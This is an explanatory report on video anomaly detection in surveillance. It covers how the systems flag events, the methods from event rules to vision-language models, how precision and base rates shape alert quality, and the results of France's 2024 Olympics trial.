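# Video anomaly detection in surveillance: what it can flag, who it flags, and how it is validated

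## What is video anomaly detection, and how is it used to watch people?

Video anomaly detection is software that marks moments in camera footage as unusual, suspicious or forbidden, and alerts a person who can check the footage and decide what to do. Police forces, transport operators, cities, schools and shops use it to watch the public, mostly on live video. Some systems use a model trained on example footage. Others use an event rule, a condition that somebody sets by hand, such as a person entering a marked zone. The name fits trained models better, because a rule about a marked zone doesn't depend on what is normal there. But sellers and legal scholars use the name for both, and control room staff get much the same alert from either.

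In one case in France, someone entered a railway tunnel closed to the public, and detection software alerted a video operator at SNCF, the national railway company. The operator checked the live picture, saw the trespasser and called in a team from the railway's own security service. The official report of the offence names the operator as the person who observed it and does not mention the software. The case comes from the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of a committee that French law set up to assess a trial of such software around the 2024 Olympic Games.

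### From camera to patrol

People decide in advance what will set off an alert. In the French trial, the suppliers first trained their algorithms on many short clips, each labeled for whether the event in question occurred. Staff then calibrated the software for each camera by drawing a polygon on the picture, choosing which events the software should look for inside it, and setting the threshold above which it sends an alert. The software stopped learning after that, so any later improvement had to come from better settings or camera positions.

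SNCF ran the software on up to 300 video feeds at a time, out of 11,000 fixed cameras in Paris-region stations. For each feed, the software needs a value to compare with the threshold. For crowding, this can be a count. Operators in the trial often set the alert for groups of more than ten people, with more than five per square metre. A learned model instead gives each stretch of video an anomaly score, which is higher for more abnormal footage. *Video surveillance anomaly detection using AI to catch odd behaviors automatically*, by the software company Fora Soft, describes this score as a measure of how far live footage strays from learned normal behaviour. People choose the threshold in both cases, and workload can drive their choice. According to the Comité d’évaluation, Cannes, the only town in the trial, raised its thresholds after a first round to reduce its officers' workload.

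SNCF's operators received only the camera, date, time and type of event with each alert. The software did not mark the person or object that had triggered it, so operators had to find the cause themselves, checking neighbouring cameras if necessary. SNCF preferred this because it wanted staff to analyse the image without being influenced by the software. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, would have liked the cause to be highlighted. At RATP, operators in a separate room checked alerts first and passed plausible cases to the security control room, which decided whether to send anyone.

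Finally, a patrol must be close enough to act on the alert. Even a correct alert that someone is crossing the tracks is useless if the nearest guard is several minutes away. The Comité d'évaluation notes that SNCF did not use the software in stations where no agent could respond in time.

### Neighbouring tools

Several other kinds of software run on the same cameras, and news reports often call them all "AI surveillance". *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a 2025 article in the *Texas Law Review*, distinguishes three police uses of video software: watching live feeds as a "virtual patrol", searching recorded footage after an incident, and receiving alerts about anomalies. Face recognition is a separate technique that can be used in any of the three.

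These tools are easiest to tell apart by what the user wants to find out. Face recognition is used to identify a person. Baba (2026), in *Caught In A Second! Indore Police To Deploy AI Cameras*, reports that police in Indore, India, plan to install cameras at eight to ten busy places and compare passing faces with a database of more than 3,200 suspects and habitual offenders. A search of recorded footage is used to find where someone or something has been. When the actor Jussie Smollett reported an attack in Chicago, police used public and private cameras to trace the suspects' movements backwards from the scene, and his account lost credibility. Number-plate readers are used to track cars in a similar way. Chatellier (2026), in *Flock, l’entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis*, describes a network of 120,000 cameras that identify and follow vehicles across the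 United States.

Anomaly detection checks whether something is happening in a scene that should not be, and it can do this without identifying anyone. The law required the French trial to work this way. Its software could flag an unattended bag, but nobody could use it to find the bag's owner.

In practice, only a setting may separate detecting events from identifying people. The Dallas Observer reported in August 2026 that the city's Verkada police cameras come with both crowd detection and face recognition. The police told the paper that they do not use the face recognition and have no plans to. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026), an investigation into software that the city of Toulouse tried out, quotes an assurance that the technology is ready to pick out a wanted person live from a photograph if the law ever permits it. A method developed by Prevent, a European research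 programme, falls between the two. It finds a person again by clothing colour and general shape, without biometric data. SNCF and RATP cancelled their tests of it because French law did not provide for this kind of search, the Comité d'évaluation explains.

### Why operators want it, and what sellers offer

SNCF has about 70,000 cameras, 20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains, but only a few dozen video operators. If fifty operators were on duty at once, each would have 1,400 cameras to watch. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2019) cites advice from US Justice Department experts that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes of watching monitors. He also points out that most recorded video goes unwatched because collecting it has become cheap but paying someone to watch it is still expensive.

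Software could reduce the number of officers needed to watch footage, which appeals to small forces as well as large ones. The Belize police want it to analyse their camera footage so that more officers can stay on the streets, according to Greater Belize Media's *Police Want AI Surveillance, But What About Your Privacy?* (2026). The *Texas Law Review* article gives the example of illegal dumping along a river. No police force will post officers on the bank for weeks, but an alert for trucks near the water costs little.

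Stanley found that by 2019 companies already claimed to detect loiterers, people moving the wrong way or entering forbidden areas, and objects left behind or taken away. Sellers have since claimed more. Irisity's product page, *Intelligent Video Analytics*, adds running, falls and fights. Fora Soft's *Anomaly detection in surveillance video identifying unusual behavior and security threats* has the longest list, which also includes fence climbing, prolonged immobility, weapons, crowd density, movement against the flow and panic. The French company Veesion offers detection of suspicious gestures, a type of product that shops buy to catch shoplifters. All of these capabilities are sellers' claims, which are not evidence of how well the products work.

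To detect intrusion, wrong-way movement and crowding, the software needs to track where people are, which way they move and how many there are. An abandoned bag is harder to detect because the software must also work out that nobody nearby owns it. Fights, loitering and theft are difficult because the software must interpret what people are doing. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* gives the example of an assault and a bear hug, which only context tells apart. The French government allowed eight events in its trial: abandoned objects, weapons, wrong-way movement, entry into a closed zone, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movement, crowd density and fire. Loitering, fighting and shoplifting were not among them.

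Sellers market video anomaly detection for almost any place with a camera. *Product spotlight on video surveillance* (Sutherland, 2025) presents IntelliSee for schools, health care, company premises and public spaces. It sends alerts for trespassing, loitering, fallen people and slippery floors. In August 2026, a press release in Police Magazine, *ZeroEyes, Advantech & Camden Police Partner to Bring AI Gun Detection Technology* (2026), announced gun detection for the Caesar Rodney School District in Delaware.

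### How widespread it is

Police probably use video anomaly detection less than its marketing suggests. In 2025, *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* found that few police systems used it yet, because it is hard to specify in advance what a suspicious event looks like across a whole city. Where police did use it, the usual trigger was movement in a place that should have been empty, such as a park or a parking lot at night. Software that picks out suspicious actions, such as those of a robber, was still largely limited to pilot projects.

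Reports from 2026 describe growing use of AI cameras, but it is not always clear what the cameras detect. *Deploying AI-powered CCTV networks to safeguard the cities of tomorrow* (2026), a Malaysian report in The Star, says city councils are increasingly installing AI camera networks. *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026), from News From The States, describes a growing network of AI cameras that tracks pedestrians and motorists in Trenton, New Jersey. Tracking is not anomaly detection, though, and an "AI camera" may only read number plates. *Verticalization Is Key to Video Analytics Expansion*, from the market research firm ABI Research, calls schools a fairly difficult market because of privacy concerns and tight budgets. The firm expects interested schools to start with plate readers in the parking lot, or sometimes weapons detection.

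The figures are firmer for France, where the trial covered at most about 800 cameras in some 70 places. SNCF supplied 300 of the feeds, less than half a percent of its cameras. These official figures exclude any use outside the trial. The Comité d'évaluation reports that Nice, Marseille and other cities had started projects with such software before the 2023 law authorised the trial, and that it heard indications that some local authorities were still using unlawful systems afterwards.

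### Counting the errors

A detector can be right or wrong both when it raises an alert and when it doesn't. Suppose a railway splits its footage into 100,000 one-minute clips, and someone trespasses in 100 of them. The numbers below are invented.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trespass | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| No trespass | 999 false positives | 98,901 true negatives | 99,900 |
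| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of real events that raise an alert, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary clips that raise an alert, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Although the software gives the right answer for 99% of all clips, an operator who checks every alert will find no real event in about eleven out of twelve.

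The cause is the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in the footage. Here it is 0.1%. The four quantities are tied together:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

If trespass were ten times as common, the same software's precision would rise to about 48%. At the original base rate, the railway would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.09% for half the alerts to be correct. Most events that people want to detect are rare, so low precision is a problem nearly everywhere the technology is used. Because precision depends on how common the event is, a figure from a busy test site is a poor guide to precision at a quiet one.

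Real alerts do not always fit the table. A maintenance worker in a closed zone sets off an alert that matches the settings exactly but needs no action. The Comité d’évaluation calls this an "operational" false positive, but "correct but useless alert" is a clearer name because the software made no mistake. An alert for a suitcase is even harder to classify if the owner is standing just outside the frame. Under SNCF's own convention for such cases, a bucket or a broom did not count as a relevant find, while an opaque bag might. Another operator could use a different convention and report a different precision for the same software.

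The term "false positives" can also be misread. When RATP reported 78% false positives for abandoned objects, it meant that 78% of the alerts were wrong (a precision of 22%), not that 78% of ordinary moments set off an alert. Finding false negatives requires someone to watch the footage independently, which the operators in the French trial seldom did, so their figures mostly leave recall unknown.

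### Three senses of misuse

One way to misuse this software is to use it for a purpose that violates the law or people's rights. France's data protection regulator, for example, found that Veesion's gesture detection did not comply with European data protection law. In June 2024, a judge at the country's highest administrative court rejected the company's challenge.

It can also mean using the software in ways that no one has shown to work. A town that relied on fall detection to send help would be taking that risk. The Comité d'évaluation reports that in Cannes, the software mistook a pavement for a person lying on the ground.

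Video anomaly detection can also make errors that fall unfairly on some groups. In the French trial, the software sometimes classed people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects.

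## How does the software decide that something is abnormal?

Developers have to give the software a standard of what is normal, because camera footage does not contain one. They can write rules that define forbidden events, let a model learn what is ordinary at a place, train a model on videos that people have labelled normal or abnormal, or describe the event in words to a model that handles both images and text. Each method determines in advance which events the software can flag and which it will miss even when it works well.

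Researchers divide the learned methods more finely. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) lists five families, but two of them are mainly ways to build or train a network and could be used with almost any standard of abnormality. The list leaves out event rules because nobody trains them.

### Event rules

Software must find people and follow them from frame to frame before it can test a rule about them. *CHAD* (Danesh Pazho, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues, 2022) did this with widely used tools on footage of a car park. A detection program drew a box around each person in each frame. A tracking program then linked the boxes over time and gave each person a number that stayed the same from one frame to the next.

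Once the software has given everyone in view a box and a number, it applies rules based on simple geometry and arithmetic. The limits below are invented, except for the density figure, which comes from the French trial.

| Rule | What the software computes | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | Whether the foot of a person's box lies inside the polygon drawn on the picture | Inside for more than one second |
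| Direction | The angle between the person's path and the permitted direction | More than 120 degrees |
| Density | The number of people in the polygon divided by its area | More than five per square metre |
| Waiting time | The time since the person's number first appeared in the polygon | More than three minutes |

Rules like these can flag anything that can be defined as a position, movement, count or duration, but they miss events that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, a stabbing in an open square breaks no zone or direction rule. The rules also cannot distinguish a trespasser from a maintenance worker, so they produce alerts that are correct but useless.

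Mistakes by the detector and the tracker also affect a rule's alerts. Danesh Pazho and colleagues found that their tools sometimes missed people completely, and they filled gaps of up to half a second by assuming steady movement. Longer gaps can restart the clock in a waiting-time rule. If a pillar hides a man just before his three minutes are up, and the tracker gives him a new number when he reappears, he can stand there for almost six minutes without an alert. If the tracker swaps the numbers of two people who pass each other, someone who has just arrived may trigger an alert for the other person's waiting time.

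### Learned normality

In a second approach, developers train a model only on ordinary footage, which is easy to collect, and the software flags whatever fits the model badly. This requires no list of forbidden events.

One common model is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes a clip into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the clip from that list. Training adjusts the network until it rebuilds ordinary clips well. The anomaly score of a new clip is its reconstruction error:

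s = ||x − x̂||²

The score is the sum of the squared differences between the clip's pixel values, x, and those of the rebuilt version, x̂. If three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the network returns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the score is 0.02. If it returns 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4, the score is 0.57. *CRCL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, in which the network predicts the next frame from earlier ones and the score is the prediction error.

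Other models estimate how probable a clip is, given the footage they learned from, and use

s = −log p(x)

The anomaly score depends only on how probable a clip is, not on whether it shows harm. A clip with a probability of one half scores 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. A cyclist on the footpath and a man collapsing get the same score if each has a probability of one in a thousand. ADOC, a research dataset, accordingly labels everything except walking as anomalous, including a conversation and a bird flying past. Harmful behaviour can also pass as normal if it is common. Where people cross the tracks every day and the training footage shows them doing so, the model learns that crossing is normal.

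Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) argued in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* that it is very difficult or impossible to define normality in a way that covers every normal behaviour, and that the same behaviour can be normal in one setting and abnormal in another. Some of the methods they criticised learned what was normal from the opening part of a video and produced false alarms when the scene changed later in the day.

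Better networks can still fail in two opposite ways. Liu and colleagues point out that a model may flag ordinary behaviour because it happens in a new scene, or may rebuild abnormal events so well that it misses them. A network that could copy any clip exactly would give every clip a score of zero. Developers therefore need a model general enough to accept new kinds of normal footage but too limited to reproduce a fight, and such a model may not exist for a given camera. Liu and colleagues try to make normal and abnormal footage easier to tell apart by separating the background of a scene from the behaviour in it, and report steady results even with half the training data.

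Some normality models use body movements instead of the video image. A separate program reduces each person to a skeleton of points on the body, 17 of them in the CHAD dataset, and the model learns how these skeletons usually move. Danesh Pazho and colleagues recommend the method because it needs far less computing power and protects privacy better. They also say that it removes demographic bias, which goes too far. A skeleton leaves out skin colour and clothing, but it keeps posture and gait, so someone who walks with a limp still moves differently from most people in the training footage. The model also cannot detect smoke, a weapon or an abandoned bag, because skeletons record only bodies. CHAD's list of anomalous behaviours includes playing with a ball, which the model would have to recognise from body movements alone.

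### Weak supervision

Sultani and colleagues wanted their model to learn from abnormal footage as well, but marking the exact start and end of every crime takes a lot of work. They collected 1,900 surveillance videos, 128 hours in total. Half of the videos showed one of 13 kinds of event, such as robbery, fighting or a road accident. They labeled each training video only by whether it contained anything abnormal, an approach called weak supervision.

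The method cuts every video into the same number of segments. An existing network turns each segment into a set of numbers that describe its appearance and motion, and a second network turns these into an anomaly score. Training compares abnormal videos with normal ones and tries to reduce this quantity, the ranking loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − highest score in the abnormal video + highest score in the normal video)

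Training compares the highest-scoring segment of an abnormal video with the highest-scoring segment of a normal one. At least one segment of the abnormal video must contain the event, and the highest-scoring segment is the best guess at which one. Every segment of the normal video is harmless, so its highest-scoring segment is the most likely false alarm. The loss falls as the abnormal video's top score rises above the normal video's, and reaches zero when the gap is at least 1.

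Sultani and colleagues add two terms, both computed on the abnormal video:

λ₁ × sum of (score of a segment − score of the next segment)²

λ₂ × sum of all segment scores

The smoothness term penalises sudden jumps in score between neighbouring segments, since they usually show much the same thing. The sparsity term keeps most scores low because a crime usually fills only a small part of a video. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term matters.

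This example uses invented numbers to calculate the loss for one update. Two videos have four segments each, and both constants are 0.1. The abnormal video has scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the normal video has scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The ranking loss is 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. In the abnormal video, the squared jumps between scores add up to 0.29 and the scores add up to 1.2, so the total loss is 0.8 + 0.029 + 0.12 = 0.949.

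Real training changes the scores indirectly, by changing the network's weights, but this example changes them directly to keep it short. Each update subtracts the slope times a step size of 0.1 from the score, where the slope is the rate at which the total loss grows as that score rises. For the second abnormal segment, the slope is −1 from the ranking loss, +0.14 from smoothness and +0.1 from sparsity, for a total of −0.76, so the score rises by 0.076.

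| Segment | Abnormal video, before | Abnormal video, after | Normal video, before | Normal video, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.676 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.292 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.094 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The total falls from 0.949 to about 0.79, and the two top segments are further apart than before.

This calculation does not check whether segment 2 shows the crime. If the robbery is in segment 3 and segment 2 shows customers queueing, the update raises the score for queueing. With enough videos, this error tends to cancel out, because queues also appear in normal videos, where training pushes their scores down. It does not cancel out for things that appear mainly in the abnormal videos, and these can include the background of the scene.

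A model of this kind can flag footage that resembles its abnormal training videos. It can also learn to ignore harmless oddities if its normal training videos contain them, which a model of learned normality cannot do if they are rare. Liu and colleagues accept that weak supervision works better than learned normality on footage from many different scenes, but object that it detects only the kinds of event it has learned from. A model trained on the 13 categories would not necessarily give a high score to a child climbing over a balcony.

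This approach began with the 2018 method, which newer methods have long since surpassed. According to *Parser-Free VLM Verification for Federated Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), later researchers improved how models follow events over time, added memory and reduced bias. The next big change came from CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space, so that a picture of a brawl lies close to the words "people fighting". VadCLIP and several other detectors use it to compare footage with descriptions of anomalies, while still training on whole-video labels. *Towards Video Anomaly Detection from Event Streams* (2026) describes the systems that followed, such as LAVAD, VERA and Holmes-VAU, which add a language model's reasoning.

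Later methods score much higher than the original on UCF-Crime, the dataset that Sultani and colleagues created. Researchers usually report AUC, the chance that a random abnormal frame scores higher than a random normal one. *PARSEE-VAD* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists AUCs of 78% for the original method, 88% for VadCLIP and 89% for Holmes-VAU.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in words. It has learned from a very large number of pictures paired with text, so a developer can use it without training it on examples of crimes. In principle, the user can also change what it looks for by typing a new description.

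The simplest method is to ask a model about one frame at a time. Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, built a tool that does this to help police review recordings. It takes one frame per second and prompts a model with a question such as whether the frame shows fighting. They tested four openly available models of about 7 billion parameters each on the same questions, and checked the answers against 5,909 frames they had inspected by hand. Qwen2.5-VL flagged (answered yes to) only 25% of the frames in which the crime was visible, and 6% of those in which it was not. InstructBLIP flagged 95% of the frames with a visible crime, but also 82% of those without one.

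The wording of the question also matters. When Cavasin and colleagues asked the vaguer question of whether the frame showed something that could be interpreted as the crime, another model, LLaVA-1.5, returned "uncertain" for 80% of the frames. Asking small models plain questions is therefore a poor basis for alerts. Two systems from 2026 are designed to get steadier scores from models of similar size, still without training.

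#### Cog-VADU

*Cog-VADU* (Wani, Atito and colleagues, 2026) gives the model ten frames from a ten-second window, then moves the window forward by 16 frames. The prompt contains a short text database that defines types of normal and abnormal event. It also has instructions to observe the scene, describe it, reason about it and assess how serious it is, then choose a category and give a score between 0 and 1. The description, reasoning, category and score from the previous window are included as a kind of memory.

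A final step smooths the scores. For each window, the software finds the ten descriptions that match it best, using both text and picture similarity, and replaces the window's score with a weighted average of theirs:

new score = sum of (score of match k × exp(Sₖ)) ÷ sum of exp(Sₖ)

Sₖ is the similarity between the window and match k, so close matches count for more.

On UCF-Crime, a one-line prompt asking for a description and a score reached an AUC of 71%, and the full system reached 81%. When Wani and colleagues tested the parts separately, adding only the text database raised average precision from 22% to 34%. Average precision is high when the top-scoring frames are truly abnormal. A prompt that listed the categories without the database's definitions did not improve it. What people write in the database therefore considerably affects what the system flags.

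Two case studies from Cog-VADU's developers illustrate what language adds. UR-DMU, an older weakly supervised model, gave a televised arm-wrestling match an anomaly score of 0.999, presumably because of the struggling bodies. Cog-VADU recognised a sporting event and gave it 0.15. For a night-time video of missiles being shot down over Tel Aviv, UR-DMU's score never rose above 0.054, while Cog-VADU's was 0.95. The developers chose both videos, so the examples show that such corrections are possible but provide little evidence of how often they happen.

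In another video, water flooded a playroom. Cog-VADU described the flood correctly and scored it 0.92, but labeled it "Suspicious" because the database had no category for floods. An operator who saw only the category might expect to find a suspicious person.

A memory can also pass on mistakes. To test this, Wani and colleagues replaced the notes from the first window of 20 videos with false ones, such as a report of a masked person with a weapon. The peak error in the score averaged about 0.5. In every run, typically after one window, the score returned to within 0.1 of its original course and stayed there for at least two windows. Recovery took longest in dark footage with partly hidden figures, where the false note was hard to rule out. Wani and colleagues conclude that errors do not build up, and their results support this, but the last scores in each video still differed from the originals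 by 0.14 to 0.18 on average, so the effect had not fully disappeared.

#### PARSEE-VAD

Every two seconds, Wang and colleagues' PARSEE-VAD shows the model nine recent frames and asks questions with two possible answers, A and B. Without waiting for a written reply, it measures how strongly the model's output favors one letter over the other and uses this margin as evidence. On UCF-Crime, this method reached an AUC of 85%, compared with 80% for asking the same model to give a score from 0 to 100.

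The model's decision also depends on the order of the options. When Wang and colleagues swapped "Normal" and "Abnormal", the decision changed in 8% to 24% of cases, depending on the dataset. PARSEE-VAD therefore runs each question in both orders and averages the margins.

The software always checks whether the event is normal or abnormal, and whether the frames show clear physical change over time. If the event looks abnormal and the frames show such change, it checks for forceful contact between people, such as hitting, pushing or restraining. If the evidence of abnormality is strong but there is no such contact, it checks for events involving objects, vehicles or surroundings, such as a collision or a forced door.

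The answers then raise or lower the first margin. Call the margins q for abnormality, c for change and f for forceful contact. When q is positive and the object question does not arise, the rule is

adjusted score = q + 0.75 × q × E

If c is negative, E = −tanh(|c|). Otherwise, E = tanh(c) × tanh(f). The tanh function converts any number to one between −1 and 1, so no answer can dominate completely.

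Suppose a fight gives q = 2, c = 1.5 and f = 1.5. E is then 0.82, and the score rises from 2 to 3.2. If a man lying motionless on a platform gives q = 2 and c = −1.5, E is −0.91 and the score falls to 0.64. These numbers are invented, but the effect is real. The question about change excludes a person already lying down or a fire already burning. On UCF-Crime, the answer was negative for 71% of the abnormal moments in arson videos and 1.3% of those in fighting videos. A negative answer also stops the software from asking about objects and surroundings, so the score for a steady fire falls and the answers to those questions cannot raise it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It matters in practice because the French trial covered both fires and people on the ground after a fall.

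Speed is another constraint. PARSEE-VAD takes an average of 1.4 seconds to process each two seconds of video on a professional graphics card, so one card can keep up with only about one of SNCF's 300 feeds.

### Definition blindness

If users can describe an anomaly in words, their description should make a difference. A detector that receives the word "shooting" should give a high score to a shooting and a lower one to an explosion, and the scores should change places when the user types "explosion". Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, tested whether this happens. They use the term "definition blindness" for the failure. In the clearest case, the score s depends only on the video V and stays the same for every definition z:

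s(V, z) = a(V)

Song and Lee began with LaGoVAD, a detector designed to accept definitions from users. One part of it computes scores before the definition enters the network. They ran this part alone through Drift@5, a test other researchers designed for changing definitions. On XD-Violence, a public collection of violent videos, the full detector had an AUC of 85.9% and this part alone had 84.7%. On MSAD, another public dataset, the figures were 85.2% and 84.7%. A detector could therefore do well on the test without using the user's definition.

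The reason is that Drift@5 compares the wanted event with everything else at once, and nearly everything else is ordinary footage. The result is a weighted average:

AUC = w × (AUC against ordinary frames) + (1 − w) × (AUC against other anomalies)

The weight w is the share of ordinary frames in the comparison, which was 88% to 96% in the three datasets that Song and Lee used. On UCF-Crime, LaGoVAD scored 80.8% against ordinary frames and 49.9%, no better than chance, against other anomalies. Its overall score was still 0.964 × 80.8 + 0.036 × 49.9 = 79.7%, so its complete failure to tell one anomaly from another lowered the score by about one point.

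Song and Lee therefore devised three measures that a blind detector cannot pass:

- **Telling anomalies apart.** They remove all ordinary frames and measure whether the wanted event scores higher than other anomalies. Chance gives about 50%.
- **Gain from the right definition.** They keep the frames the same and compare the AUC under the matching definition with the average under the wrong ones. A blind detector gains 0 points.
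- **Picking the right event.** They take a video with at least two kinds of anomaly and measure how much the matching definition helps to single out the matching event. Again, a blind detector gains 0 points.

For the last measure, Song and Lee mostly spliced two events from different videos into one sequence. They also used 43 real videos that contained several kinds of event. The table shows the results on XD-Violence. The first three rows are specialised detectors, and the next four are general vision-language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. DeCoS is Song and Lee's method.

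| Detector | Telling anomalies apart (%) | Gain from the right definition (points) | Picking the right event, spliced videos (points) | Picking the right event, real videos (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 41.0 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| PLOVAD | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VadCLIP | 60.8 | 5.0 | 21.9 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 55.4 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| InternVL3 | 71.1 | 20.9 | 36.2 | −2.6 |
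| Qwen2.5-VL | 68.4 | 19.2 | 34.2 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 66.5 | 17.7 | 27.1 | −6.1 |
| DeCoS | 87.1 | 49.2 | 53.5 | 36.1 |

The definition had hardly any effect on LaGoVAD on any of the three datasets. PLOVAD's results were zero because its anomaly score does not use the definition. The definition had some effect on VadCLIP, but much less than its 89% on Drift@5 would suggest.

The general models did better, but only on the spliced videos. Song and Lee showed them one frame at a time and asked them to score, from 0.00 to 1.00, whether the described event was happening. On the spliced videos, three of the four clearly changed their scores when the definition changed, but on the real videos they no longer did. Song and Lee say that the real videos confirm their other results, which is true of DeCoS and VadCLIP but not of the general models. The general models may have done worse on the real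 videos because the events in them share a setting and may run into each other, while the two halves of a spliced video differ in everything, including the place and the people. With only 43 videos, the figures are rough.

DeCoS measures how well a clip matches each definition, then subtracts the average from each score. If a clip matches "shooting" at 0.30, "explosion" at 0.28 and "riot" at 0.26, subtraction leaves 0.02, 0 and −0.02. This removes what the three have in common, roughly that something violent is happening. A small trained network refines these differences, and the software multiplies the result by a general anomaly score.

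DeCoS produced the best results on all three measures, though Song and Lee trained it for exactly this task and also wrote the tests. It still worked when they replaced the names of events with descriptions such as "a person firing a gun". But every description referred to one of the datasets' own categories, and Song and Lee do not claim that DeCoS would work for any definition a user might invent.

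The finding matters to anyone who approves a system for one purpose. If a town permits software to look for abandoned bags and an operator types "abandoned bag", the software may still raise alerts for fights, falls or anything else that looks dramatic. Song and Lee did not test Cog-VADU or PARSEE-VAD, but both have features that raise the same doubt. Cog-VADU gave the flood a high score although its database did not define floods. That is useful for catching every hazard, but it is a problem if the software is permitted to look for only some of them. PARSEE-VAD's first question is whether the event is abnormal, and it does not name any event.

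### Why no design observes intent

Many of the events that operators want to detect depend on what a person intends. Someone who puts a bottle into a bag in a shop may be stealing it or may plan to pay at the till. The two look the same until the person reaches the exit, and even someone who leaves without paying may have forgotten.

Suppose a man stands beside a bicycle rack at night for four minutes, then bends over a lock. A waiting-time rule flags him because he stayed too long. A model that has learned normal activity flags him because few people do this at that hour, and a weakly supervised model flags him because the footage resembles videos of theft. A vision-language model may describe him as trying to steal a bicycle, which is a guess based on his posture, the darkness and the lock, even though it reads like an observation. The footage would look the same if the bicycle were his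 and the lock were stiff, so all four could flag him by mistake.

The descriptions Song and Lee used show how visible signs replace intent. One describes arson as "a person deliberately setting property on fire". A camera cannot record whether an act is deliberate, and an alternative description instead refers to a person holding a lighter to a flammable liquid. For shoplifting, one description has the person hide goods under their clothing while glancing around for observers, but nervous customers and people looking for staff also glance around.

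Some researchers try to infer intention directly. *Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Anomaly-Connected Components and Intention Reasoning* (2026) is one example, but it builds on CLIP, so it also relies on pictures and their similarity to text. More context can improve a guess about intention. For example, a longer recording might show the man arriving on the same bicycle.

In their more specific questions, Wang and colleagues account for this limit by telling the model to judge only visible contact or events, not whether a scene is suspicious or criminal. They also warn against treating an anomaly score as a finding of intent or guilt. Cavasin and colleagues make a similar point about the police tool, where a "yes" from the model selects a frame for an officer to examine but does not establish that a crime took place.

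## What did it flag when it was tested in public places?

Between April and December 2024, four French operators used video anomaly detection at 33 public events, from pop concerts to the Olympic Games. It was good at detecting people in places closed to the public, though staff rarely needed to do anything about them. It was poor at finding abandoned objects, and so bad at detecting falls and fires that the operators barely used it for either. Trials in London and Germany looked for aggressive or criminal behaviour, but there are far fewer figures to judge them by.

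### The French trial

A May 2023 law allowed the trial until the end of March 2025, only to protect sports, leisure and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The software could look only for the eight kinds of situation the government had approved, and the law banned face recognition and any other use of biometric data.

The Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the town of Cannes took part, but the Interior Ministry chose their software. A national laboratory tested five products on footage that the ministry had prepared, and the ministry based its choice 60% on technical quality and 40% on price. Wintics came first for the Paris region and for public transport, so all three Paris operators used its product. Cannes used one from Videtics. ChapsVision won a region where nobody took part. The results therefore cover only two products, and mostly the one from Wintics.

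Each operator picked the events it wanted. SNCF and RATP chose closed zones, crowd movement, crowd density and abandoned objects. The police left out abandoned objects because they saw little use in detecting them in the street. Wintics did not offer weapon detection because it did not think its software was good enough, so only Cannes tested that feature.

The operators had about four months to practise before the Olympics. The Paris police used fewer than ten cameras at most of their Olympic sites and kept no statistics there, saying officers were not yet used to the tool, so their figures come from the Paralympics a few weeks later. *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a review by two senators for the French Senate's law committee, puts the cost of the whole trial at about 0.9 million euros.

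### What it flagged

The table shows the counts the operators gave the Comité d'évaluation and the precision calculated from them. SNCF's total for six events includes its Olympic alerts.

| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | Correct | False | Precision | Useful to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Closed zone | 1,546 | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 |
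| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 |
| SNCF, six events | Closed zone | 893 | 660 | 233 | 74% | Not given |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 629 | 206 | 423 | 33% | Not given |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 102 | 168 | 38% | 21 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Crowd density | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | Not given |
| Police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 359 | 42 | 90% | Not given |
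| Police, Paralympics | Wrong-way movement | 21 | 21 | 0 | 100% | Not given |
| Police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 4 | 3 | 57% | Not given |
| Police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | Not given |
| Police, Paralympics | All four events | 431 | 386 | 45 | 90% | 55 |
| Cannes, film festival | All events | 37,194 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0 |

The operators defined a useful alert differently. RATP counted the alerts that its screening room passed on to the security control room. SNCF counted objects that might have justified a check, and the police counted alerts that the control room could act on in some way. The zero for Cannes means that no alert required sending an officer.

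#### Correct alerts that nobody needed

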